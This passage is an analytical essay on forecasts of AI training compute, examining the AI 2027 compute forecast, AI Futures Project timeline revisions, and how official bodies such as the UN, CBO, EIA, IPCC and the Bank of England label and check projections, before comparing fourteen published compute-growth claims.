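Kumar and Manning write that the choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the largest training run depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after other models have reached 10^28. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to keep the power to change even a threshold that moves automatically. A moving threshold could also reveal private information. The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, and if it publishes a threshold of exactly a tenth of that size, anyone can work out a figure that the developer may have wanted to keep private.

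The Commission might be able to use both a fixed and a relative threshold, since it has said that it could add thresholds as well as change the present one. It could keep the fixed threshold for notifications, which cost little to process, and use the relative one to decide which models get the most expensive tests. If the GovAI medians are right, the evaluation unit would then have about 15 new models a year to test thoroughly, even as notifications rose towards 50.

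## The AI 2027 compute forecast

Kumar and Manning gave most of the weight in their growth estimate to a rate of 3.4x a year from Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) makes predictions, using the words "we expect", whereas the International AI Safety Reports describe what follows if trends continue. The forecast runs to December 2027 and provides the hardware assumptions for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI before the end of 2027.

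### From chips to training runs

Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow by about 2.25x a year in computing power, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This is because Dean expects manufacturers to get 1.35x as much computing power from a given area of chip each year, and to produce 1.65x as much chip area.

The leading company's share of that stock also grows, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% three years later. Dean summarizes this as growth of 1.5x a year, and 2.25 × 1.5 gives the 3.4x that Kumar and Manning used. In a later part of the forecast, the share grows only 1.4x a year, which would give 3.15x. Over three years, the leader's compute would grow 39-fold at the higher rate and 31-fold at the lower.

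The last step is to decide how much of this compute goes into training. For Agent-2, the story's main model of 2026, Dean's figures are

38 million × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

Running for a year at 30% utilisation, these would perform about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which Dean rounds up.

| Model | Training period | Share of world compute | Part used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
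|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 10^27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10^27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10^28 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 10^28 more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 10^28 more |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 add training to the large model of 2026, bringing the total to 4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 gives nearly 3 × 10^28 FLOP for the same date. The two figures are close, but training compute in Dean's forecast grows quickly at first and then more slowly. The early growth is fast partly because Agent-2 trains for a full year, although Epoch AI thinks a training run stops being worthwhile after nine months. Growth later slows because OpenBrain shifts compute to research experiments, which use 35% of its total by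 late 2027, compared with 4% for the leading company in 2024.

### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Computing power per area of chip | Extrapolation of an Epoch AI trend, checked against Nvidia's announced and rumoured chips |
| Area of chips produced | Suppliers' plans, adjusted by judgement |
| Leading company's share of world compute | Announced spending for 2025, then judgement |
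| Part of its compute used for training | An estimate from OpenAI's reported costs in 2024, then judgement |

The forecast relies on judgement even where company plans are available. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6x a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both would reach 2x, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The two adjustments nearly cancel, but applying only the optimistic one would put growth in world compute at 2.7x a year, compared with 1.8x for only the pessimistic one.

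Dean attaches no probabilities to these figures and gives few ranges, but labels each part of the forecast. The parts on chip production and companies' shares are "an informed forecast", while the part on how the leading company divides its compute is "a best guess not an informed forecast". Dean also labels the part on training runs as informed, although it depends on that guessed division. Dean is more candid about this in the summary, warning that everything after the first two parts is far more conditional on the rapid progress in the story.

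### A story, a most likely year and a median

Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. *AI 2027* encouraged this reading to some extent by calling its scenario a "best guess" and stating that its goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note clarifying that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

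The most likely year and the median differ whenever a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 8% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, even though the event has an 80% chance of not happening that year. The median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%.

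A scenario written as a story has to specify a date and details such as who leads, how many chips they have, and what the Chinese government does. Even if each detail is the most likely option, the combination is very improbable. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is mainly a recommendation. *AI 2040* explains that it uses a concrete timeline because a concrete scenario needs one, and that its predictions are the effects that would follow if governments adopted its plan.

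In the *AI 2027* scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The project's timelines model gave a median of December 2028 for this milestone. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a personal median of 2030 after allowing for mistakes in the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports both medians and says that 2030 now looks more accurate than 2028.

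Dean's forecast that training's share of compute will fall to 20% depends on when AI automates research, but the estimates of chip supply and company shares don't. Someone who expects that automation in 2030 has no reason to expect the fall in 2027.

The August update also cleared up a more basic ambiguity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would happen, or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The project's supplementary materials had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming there would be none. From then on, all its dates would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which made them, in the terms used here, projections with probabilities attached. To get the overall chance of a milestone, readers now have to estimate the chance of a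 slowdown themselves. For example, if a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 on that assumption, and there is a 30% chance that governments or companies slow down enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35%.

### Would slower compute growth matter?

Outside researchers have questioned whether compute can keep growing this fast and what would happen if it didn't. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will build in steps, seeing what each one earns before deciding on the next, rather than commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, and that each step takes longer as the projects get larger. Dean's forecast doesn't include pauses for evaluation, though this matters less over three years than it would over ten.

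Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower compute growth would affect capabilities. They use METR's time horizon, the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by how long they take people. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic improvements, so the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If compute took twice as long to double, so would the time horizon. They describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model rules out by assumption the possibility, on which *AI 2027* depends, that AI could speed up its own development through better software alone.

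The AI Futures Project accepts that compute growth will probably slow but expects a smaller effect. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and research staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, six months to a year later.

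More recent evidence supports the project's view that AI can speed up research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. But Anthropic's computing capacity was also growing rapidly, so the estimate doesn't show how much AI researchers could achieve if the supply of new chips slowed.

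### What the chips went into

By early 2026, most links in Dean's chain could be compared with estimates of what had happened:

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | Over 15 million |
| Leading company, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | About 1.6 million | OpenAI: 1.7 million |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI: about $17 billion |
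| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | OpenAI: $50 billion expected |
| Largest training run by February 2026 (FLOP) | 4 × 10^27 | Largest known: 5 × 10^26 |

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes the database of chip sales used to estimate the world's stock. Dean was nearly right about the total, but partly because two errors offset each other. Emberson reports that capacity has grown 3.3x a year, which implies about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Dean had assumed 8.5 million, including about 2 million from before 2023, followed by slower growth. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million. From the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for May, growth of 3.3x a year would reach 40 million by then, and growth of 2.25x would reach 32 million.

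The forecast for the leading company was even more accurate. Dean's figure is well inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI of 1.3 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents. The company's share of world compute has risen somewhat faster than Dean expected and still seems to be rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about four times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier, compared with Dean's 3.4x.

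The forecast for the largest training run was too high by a factor of eight, if the largest known run is really the largest. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the largest run as a possible exception. Its best guess was that no company had trained anything substantially larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but it stressed that it was extremely uncertain. Dean counts all the training that goes into a model, and expected about half of it in 2025 to be post-training, which outside estimates may miss. Leaving out post-training could explain a factor of two, but hardly a factor of eight.

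The chips arrived and the leading company got its share, but it apparently didn't devote 40% of its chips to one model for eight months. Dean had labelled that part of the forecast a best guess.

### How the authors changed their minds

The project has lowered its long-range compute forecast. Its 2025 forecast was that AI would use 435 gigawatts of power worldwide by 2030, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a policy scenario about Europe. An earlier draft of that page gives the project's newer figure, 300 gigawatts. If both figures are for the end of 2030, then starting from the 62 gigawatts in Dean's table, growth in power use after 2027 falls from about 1.9x a year to 1.7x. Europe 2031 attributes the lower forecast mainly to a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Dean had partly anticipated this, expecting a shortage of chip-making capacity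 to cut growth in production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027.

The dates for AI milestones have moved much more. The project's forecasts got later during 2025 and then earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026, his median was November 2027. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

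The main reasons for this were faster progress on coding tasks and then METR's estimate for Anthropic. New compute data had little to do with it. Halstead, who was by then more optimistic about investment, noted in August that nobody had updated the series of compute inputs since December 2025. The August grading of *AI 2027*, which put progress at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, also left out the compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. The two-year change in the project's dates therefore doesn't mean that its view of compute has changed as much.

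### What a policy reader gains and gives up

Dean expects AI to use about 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. A grid planner can put an expected figure like this straight into a plan, but would have to judge whether trends will continue before using a figure that depends on them.

Because Dean shows each step of the forecast, readers can also replace the ones they doubt. Europe 2031 kept AI 2027's projection of world compute but rejected its assumption that the United States and China have 98% of it. It counted data centres one by one and estimated Europe's share alone at about 5%.

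Probabilities also let forecasters measure how surprising a result is. When METR's estimate for Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026, so they could see at once that something was wrong with the model. Nobody can judge Dean's eightfold miss on training runs this way, because the forecast doesn't include the probability of a miss that large.

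The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on a few people's judgement. In August 2026, three authors using the same model gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder. Their 90th percentiles were 2030, 2050 and 2070. An official who quotes "the AI Futures Project's forecast" has to pick one of these or average them, without a long record of accuracy to go by.

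Policy proposals can share this dependence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies limit the compute they spend on making AI more capable, and roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. A legislator who expects no such explosion can't use that estimate, but the audited reports it proposes on how companies use their compute might still be worth requiring. Those reports would replace the weakest guess in Dean's forecast with data. Until they exist, a regulator planning for 2027 could reasonably assume that a leading company's total compute will grow 3.4x a year, but would need a separate forecast for its largest training run.

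## How other fields label projections and forecasts

The AI Futures Project called its compute figures a forecast, while the International AI Safety Reports made theirs conditional on recent trends continuing. Demographers, budget officials, energy analysts, climate scientists and central bankers have faced the same choice for decades, and most of them publish conditional figures. They differ in how much confidence they express in the conditions, how they show uncertainty, and whether they later check their figures against what happened.

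### What the official labels mean

American demographers adopted the word "projection" after failing to predict a rise in the birth rate in the mid-1940s. Keyfitz recounts that early population forecasters had called their figures estimates, and that the error embarrassed the official agencies. Demand was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing the figures, but they didn't want the public to think that their censuses were equally unreliable. So they began to call the figures projections, which protected them from blame for errors.

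A demographic dictionary that the National Academies quote defines projections as "in general purely formal calculations", and a forecast as a projection whose assumptions someone considers realistic. A projection and a forecast can therefore contain identical numbers and differ only in whether the author believes the assumptions. Some demographers avoid the word "forecast" because it sounds too confident.

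The United Nations still calls its population figures "projections", but the central one has long been, in effect, a forecast. Keyfitz noted that by 1982 the UN described its medium variant as the more likely path, while the US Census Bureau only listed its assumptions, including net immigration of exactly 450,000 people a year, which implied that nobody entered illegally. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* offers "a range of plausible outcomes", but its main message, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, is that the world's population will probably peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion.

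The baseline in CBO (2026), from the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), shows what the federal budget would look like over ten years if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. CBO gives cut-off dates, such as 20 November 2025 for trade policy and 14 January 2026 for laws affecting the budget. Although the baseline is built on an economic forecast, CBO offers it as a benchmark for judging new bills, not as a prediction of the deficit.

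The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) also assumes current law. EIA (2016) put the disclaimer in a headline, calling its Annual Energy Outlook "a projection, not a prediction". The wording of the longer disclaimer has changed. In 2008, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* described the figures as what "might" happen given the assumptions. A later edition described them as what EIA believed "would" happen, and *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes them as what EIA believes "could" happen. The change from "would" to "could" made the claim almost impossible to disprove. With "would", EIA was wrong if the assumptions held and energy use still turned out differently.

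The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes several scenarios together, including one based on the policies that governments have announced. It does not describe any of them as a forecast.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines a projection as a possible future path that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true, such as assumptions about technology. A climate prediction is an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from its present state, typically over seasons or a decade. The distinction has a physical basis, since next year's weather patterns depend heavily on the current state of the oceans, while the temperature in 2100 depends mainly on emissions that people have yet to decide on.

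The Bank of England has moved in the opposite direction from the United Nations. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, used to present its forecasts as its "best collective judgement". The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) now describes them as projections that a majority of the committee considers reasonable baselines. The projections use financial markets' expectations for interest rates and energy prices, and government announcements for fiscal policy. The Bank acknowledges that they may not show what the committee thinks most likely.

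| Body | Central figure | How it shows uncertainty | Record of past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (population) | Medium projection | High and low variants; 80% and 95% ranges | Largely reviews by outside researchers |
| CBO (budget) | Baseline under current law | Estimates of how other economic conditions would change the budget | Reports on its economic and budget projections |
| EIA (energy) | Reference case under current law | Alternative cases without probabilities | Retrospective reports and a data file |
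| IPCC (climate) | Best estimate for each emissions scenario | Likelihood terms within each scenario, none for the scenarios themselves | Comparisons by the IPCC and outside researchers |
| Bank of England (economy) | Baseline given market prices and announced policy | Fan charts, which a 2024 review said to scrap; more use of scenarios since | Evaluation report, with more planned |

### Variants, fans and likelihood words

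The oldest way to show uncertainty is to publish a high and a low variant. In the UN's high variant, women in every country have half a child more than in the medium one. Such a variant is easy to explain, but it has no probability attached, and it requires every country to depart from the central path in the same direction. More variants don't necessarily help. Keyfitz describes an early forecaster, P. K. Whelpton, who combined three levels each of fertility, mortality and migration into 27 projections, too many to keep in mind.

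The United Nations now also simulates thousands of possible paths, takes the median as its medium projection, and publishes the ranges that contain 80% and 95% of the paths. The latest revision makes further use of probabilistic modelling (UN Population Division, 2024). This lets the United Nations state how likely it thinks an outcome is. In 2024 it estimated an 80% probability that the world's population would peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

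The IPCC uses fixed terms for probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In its 2021 report, the very likely range for warming by the end of the century is 2.1 to 3.5°C in a scenario with intermediate emissions and 3.3 to 5.7°C in one with very high emissions. Each range applies only within its scenario, and the IPCC doesn't say how likely the scenarios are, so a reader can't calculate an overall chance of warming exceeding 3°C.

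Although the highest-emissions scenario had no probability attached, researchers and journalists often called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without new policies. Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected to this label in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, arguing that such high emissions had become increasingly implausible.

The Bank of England's fan chart, introduced in 1996, showed a central path surrounded by shaded bands that widened from the latest data. The Bank expected the outcome to fall within the bands 90% of the time. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended scrapping the charts. He thought they had "weak conceptual foundations" and attracted little public attention, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE to Shift to Scenario Analysis*.

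A fan around a conditional path is also conditional. Suppose the Bank shows a 90% range for inflation that assumes the interest rates markets expect, but the committee intends to set different rates. Then the range doesn't have a 90% chance of containing actual inflation, even if the Bank's model is perfect. Scenarios avoid this problem by stating the condition, but they don't give readers the probabilities. The Bank accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations, and Reuters' *Bank of England to explain rates decisions in more detail from November* (2025) describes plans for a new section on risks and scenarios in the Bank's quarterly report.

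EIA doesn't assign probabilities to its alternative cases, so readers can't tell how surprising it is when an outcome falls outside them. Its High Oil and Gas Supply case assumes larger resources and faster technical progress than the Reference case, yet in some years US natural gas production exceeded the High Supply projection. If EIA had given that case a 5% chance of being too low, readers would have had reason to distrust the model.

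### Whether the label is enough

In "On Future Population" (1972), Keyfitz wrote that "a demographer makes a projection, and his reader uses it as a forecast". Rayer (2008) quotes this as a reason to use the two words interchangeably.

Readers have good reason to ignore the label. As Keyfitz explains, they assume that an official agency wouldn't publish useless numbers or choose assumptions it thought unreasonable. In theory they should study the assumptions and pick the set they believe, but many go straight to the results and pick the figure that looks about right. Keyfitz points out that these readers learn nothing from the calculation and might as well choose from a list of random numbers.

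A number can also shape decisions whatever its label. Keyfitz gives the example of electricity use in the *Statistical Abstract of the United States*, an official yearbook. Americans used 4,229 kilowatt-hours each in 1960 and 8,902 in 1973, and the 1975 edition gave 22,442 for 1990. That required growth of 5.6% a year, close to the 5.9% of the preceding period, even though energy prices had already jumped. The yearbook labelled the figures "requirements", and they were a strong argument for building power stations. The 1982–83 edition lowered the 1990 figure to 17,000 and labelled it "production". Actual generation in 1990 was about 12,000 kilowatt-hours per person.

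Andrew Isserman, a scholar of regional planning, argued in "Projection, Forecast, and Plan" (1984) that planners had confused the three terms in his title. A projection is the calculated result of a set of assumptions, a forecast is a statement of which future is most likely, and a plan is a description of the future people want and how to get there. A planner who builds roads for an extrapolated population has skipped the forecast and the plan. Isserman wanted planners to make real forecasts, and then to ask whether policy should change the outcome. Hsing, in *The Making of the Future*, describes the result of the confusion as a mismatch between the forecast, the plan and what eventually happens.

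Keyfitz thought that producers owed their readers probabilities. He favoured a division of labour proposed by the demographer Helmut Muhsam in 1956. The demographer publishes a probability distribution p(x) for the future population x. The user may know nothing about demography, but does know the loss L from planning for the wrong number. The user then chooses the planning figure X that makes the expected loss as small as possible:

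expected loss = ∫ L(X − x) p(x) dx

As an example of a suitable statement, Keyfitz offered a US population in 2000 of 280 million, give or take 20 million, with a probability of 0.67. Suppose that each person a service fails to provide for costs three times as much as each unused place. The best planning figure is then the one with a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of being enough. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that is about 294 million. Someone who expects empty places to be the costlier mistake would choose a figure below 280 million from the same distribution. Neither could do this with an ordinary high or low variant, because nobody knows what percentile it represents. (The 2000 census counted 281 million people.)

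Keyfitz also found it strange that the US Social Security Administration made the population forecasts its policies depend on, and compared this to auditing one's own books. A disinterested agency can still be wrong, but its errors are less likely to favour one side of an argument.

### When the reader decides the outcome

Sometimes a conditional figure is the only sensible one to give. Keyfitz visited China in 1982, when one group of leaders wanted to reduce the population to 700 million and another wanted to stabilise it at 1.2 to 1.5 billion. Officials asked him for a scientific forecast of the population, and he had to explain that there was no scientific way to predict which group would win. Two projections showing how each policy would affect the workforce and the food supply could have helped the leaders.

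CBO is in a similar position every year, and its current-law rule avoids two problems. If CBO included its own guess about future tax cuts in the baseline, a bill containing those cuts would appear to cost nothing. It would also have to predict how members of Congress will vote, which would be awkward for a non-partisan agency that works for them.

Other groups can publish a different baseline for readers with different needs. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, did so in CRFB (2026). In the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) baseline, federal debt reaches 120% of GDP in 2036. In the committee's alternative, debt reaches 131%, or about $5 trillion more, because the committee assumes that temporary tax provisions continue, larger health-insurance subsidies return, and the Supreme Court rules some tariffs illegal. A member of Congress deciding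 whether to extend the tax provisions needs CBO's figure as a starting point, while an investor in government bonds may well prefer the committee's.

The case for conditional figures is therefore strongest when the reader controls the condition. A reader who does not, such as a bondholder watching Congress or a regulator watching investors in AI data centres, also needs an estimate of how likely the condition is. An agency could publish both, but the estimate would require political judgements that many agencies understandably avoid.

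### Solar power as a test

Energy scenarios can be wrong repeatedly when the conditions they assume don't hold. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA expected 244 gigawatts by 2030, according to *The exponential growth of solar power will change the world* (The Economist, 2024). The world passed that level in 2016. The IEA's figure implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth to 2016 was about 40% a year. Its later outlooks were also too low for years.

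The IEA replies that its long-term outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts, and that the results depend on the policies assumed. EIA also underestimated solar and wind power, and it attributes this partly to tax policy. Its Reference case assumed that US tax credits for solar and wind projects would expire on the dates set in law, but Congress extended them several times. EIA also cites rapidly falling costs, equipment that produced more power for its capacity, and state requirements that utilities buy renewable energy.

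Calling the figures projections excuses only part of the error. When Congress extended a tax credit that EIA had assumed would expire, the outcome no longer tested the projection. The same is true of new state requirements. But the law didn't set solar panel prices. EIA chose its own cost assumptions, and if they were too pessimistic, the projection was wrong even as a projection.

The extensions also became predictable. If Congress has an 80% chance of renewing a credit when it is due to expire, a projection in which the credit expires on that date describes an outcome with a 20% chance. The more often Congress renews the credit, the less the Reference case resembles what a forecaster would expect, even though EIA is following its rule correctly.

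A legislator voting on whether to extend a policy still needs a projection that assumes no extension. A company deciding how many gas turbines to build doesn't need that projection, and could lose a lot of money by treating it as the expected outcome. EIA now tells such readers which way its assumption of unchanged laws tends to bias the results. New laws have generally made the economy more energy-efficient, so the Reference case usually overestimates energy use per dollar of output, just as it has underestimated renewables. This is more useful than a general disclaimer because readers can adjust for an error when they know its direction.

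### Checking a conditional figure

Several fields test old projections by running the original model with the conditions that actually occurred, to see what it would have produced. This addresses an objection critics often raise, that nobody can test a projection because its author can always blame a condition that didn't hold.

The Bank of England's largest recent forecast error came when UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. Bank staff later estimated what those forecasts would have been if the Bank had known about later shocks. The rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine accounted for about half of the error, and other global factors for most of the rest. Interest rates also rose further than the forecasts had assumed, which pushed inflation down a little. But after 2022, inflation and wage growth repeatedly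 exceeded the Bank's medium-term forecasts, and these shocks couldn't fully explain why. That suggests a fault in the Bank's understanding of how wages and prices affect each other.

The Bank also compares its forecasts with those of outside forecasters and several statistical models. None of them would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. The comparison accounts for some periods, such as a pandemic, being harder for everyone to forecast. The benchmarks use only the data available at the time, a safeguard that Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with later models lacks. The Bank still found that it has consistently overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

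Climate researchers have tested much older projections in the same way. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Four of the seven apparent failures therefore came mainly from wrong assumptions about emissions, not about how the climate would respond.

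When CBO updates its baseline, it separates the causes of the change. Between January 2025 and February 2026, it raised its projection of total deficits for 2026–2035 by $1.4 trillion. A major tax and spending law added $4.7 trillion and new immigration measures added $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs subtracted $3 trillion. The overall revision is much smaller than the policy changes behind it because tariffs offset more than half of what the other two policies added.

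EIA's retrospectives used to give tables of percentage errors in the Reference case. The latest one replaces these with charts and a data file covering most of EIA's cases since 2005. Readers can now check the alternative cases too, but they have to calculate the average error themselves.

A long record matters because a single success can mislead. According to Keyfitz, the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted an S-shaped curve to the US population and predicted the 1930 census count to within the census's own margin of error. For a while, demographers seemed able to forecast population perfectly. Then birth rates fell, and during the 1930s forecasts proved too high within two or three years of publication. In the 1940s and 1950s they were persistently too low.

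Keyfitz later measured the errors in about 1,000 population forecasts. For slow-growing populations, the typical error was 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. He applied this error to a forecast of 0.6% annual growth for the United States, which gave about a two-thirds chance that the 2020 population would be between 255 and 323 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million, which is above the range, but about one such range in three should miss. Keyfitz thought that forecasts had moderate errors for 10 or 20 years, and that much beyond this the ranges became so wide that demographers might as well admit they didn't know.

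### How readers take ranges and words

Agencies may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this with five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, and 5,780 people in total. Participants read about a figure such as the unemployment rate. Some saw only the number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read in words that the true figure might be higher or lower.

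People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or in words. A range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all, while a verbal statement tended to reduce it more. The experiments concerned present facts, which readers may expect to be more certain than forecasts, so they are indirect evidence about projections. They still give an agency little reason to leave out a range it has already calculated.

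Readers can also misread words for probabilities. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probability each of a set of sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their answers differed considerably from the IPCC's definitions, even when they could look those definitions up. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

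Errors of this kind can change a decision. Someone who reads "very likely" as 70% instead of at least 90% thinks the alternative is at least three times as probable as the IPCC meant. The same reader would probably also underestimate an unquantified "likely" in a report on AI, but would have no definition to look up. The 2014 study also tested printing the numerical range beside the words in each sentence. This brought readers closer to the intended meaning in every country and helped them distinguish the terms.

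## What the claims share and what each should state

Official statisticians usually publish a label with their projections, and often a range and a record of past errors. Authors of claims about AI compute have no shared convention. Fourteen of their claims compare as follows:

| Claim | Quantity | Data window | Growth per year | Horizon | Own label | Kind by wording | Uncertainty reported | Date passed? |
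|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute of selected models | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | "Short term" | None | Record, with reasons for continuation | Factor of 2–3 per model | No date given |
| Brockman, 2018 | Same | Same | 10.8x | 2023 | None | Forecast | None | Yes: 1,000x too high |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Cost of largest run | OpenAI's line | 11.5x | 2026 | Unsustainable trend | *Reductio*, and forecast of a slowdown | Other chip prices | Yes: growth slowed |
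| Epoch AI, 2022 | Largest run | To 2022 | Fast, then slower | 2080 | "Projections, not predictions" | Projection | Weights on three scenarios | 2025 value: 6x too low |
| Scharre, 2024 | Largest run and its cost | Up to GPT-4 | 3.3x, or falling | 2036 | Not intended as predictions | Projection | 95% band for past growth | 2025 value: close |
| Epoch AI trend study, 2024 | Notable and top-10 models | 2010–May 2024 | 4–5x | "Near future" | "Baseline for expectations" | Record and soft forecast | 90% intervals for past growth | No date given |
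| Interim report, 2024 | Largest models | Since 2010 | 4x | End of 2026 | None | Extrapolation | 40x–100x, unexplained | 31 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI feasibility study, 2024 | Largest possible run | Supply estimates | 4x | 2030 | "Likely feasible" | Feasibility estimate | 80% range for most limits | No |
| Kumar and Manning, 2025 | Models above thresholds | 2017–2023 | 4.1x | 2028 | "A Forecast" | Forecast | 90% intervals | 2025 value: too little data |
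| Epoch AI model counts, 2025 | Models above thresholds | Since 2010 | 3.4x (median scenario) | 2030 | Projections | Projection and forecast | Scenarios, 80% bands | 2026 value: too little data |
| Dean, 2025 | Chips, leading company, largest run | Company plans | 3.4x (leading company) | End of 2027 | Forecast, partly "best guess" | Forecast | Few ranges | 2025 values: chips close, run 8x too high |
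| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030*, 2025 | Largest run | Since 2010 | 4–5x | 2030 | "Extrapolating current trends" | Forecast | No probability | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Largest run | Since 2020 | 5x | 2030 | "Forecasts" | Extrapolation and feasibility estimate | None for the multiples | No |
| Epoch AI dashboard, 2026 | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 2030 | Trends | Record and soft forecast | 90% interval for past growth | No |

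A claim's label does not always match its wording. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* has "extrapolating" in its subtitle but makes predictions, while the 2026 safety report uses "forecasts" for figures from a trend line and a feasibility study. People citing a claim can also present it as a different kind of claim. In a 2018 post, OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but *AI in 2030* cites the post as an example of forecasting by extrapolation.

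Most of these authors give figures that hold only if a trend continues, but only Epoch AI's 2022 projection gives odds on how long fast growth would last. Several of the intervals cover only the past growth rate.

How much this matters depends on the advice that goes with the claim. OpenAI's call for early safety work is equally sound whether compute grows 2x or 11x a year. Advice about dates depends more on the growth rate. Developers would reach a threshold set at 100 times the largest run in about three years at 5x a year but in about six at 2.2x, and a government can't learn from an extrapolation which to plan for. Epoch AI ends its introduction to *AI in 2030* with "We must prepare for that world now", but a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on preparation would want to know how likely that world is.

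### Eight things to state

A reader needs eight pieces of information to understand a claim about AI training-compute growth. In each case below, leaving one out misled someone or easily could have.

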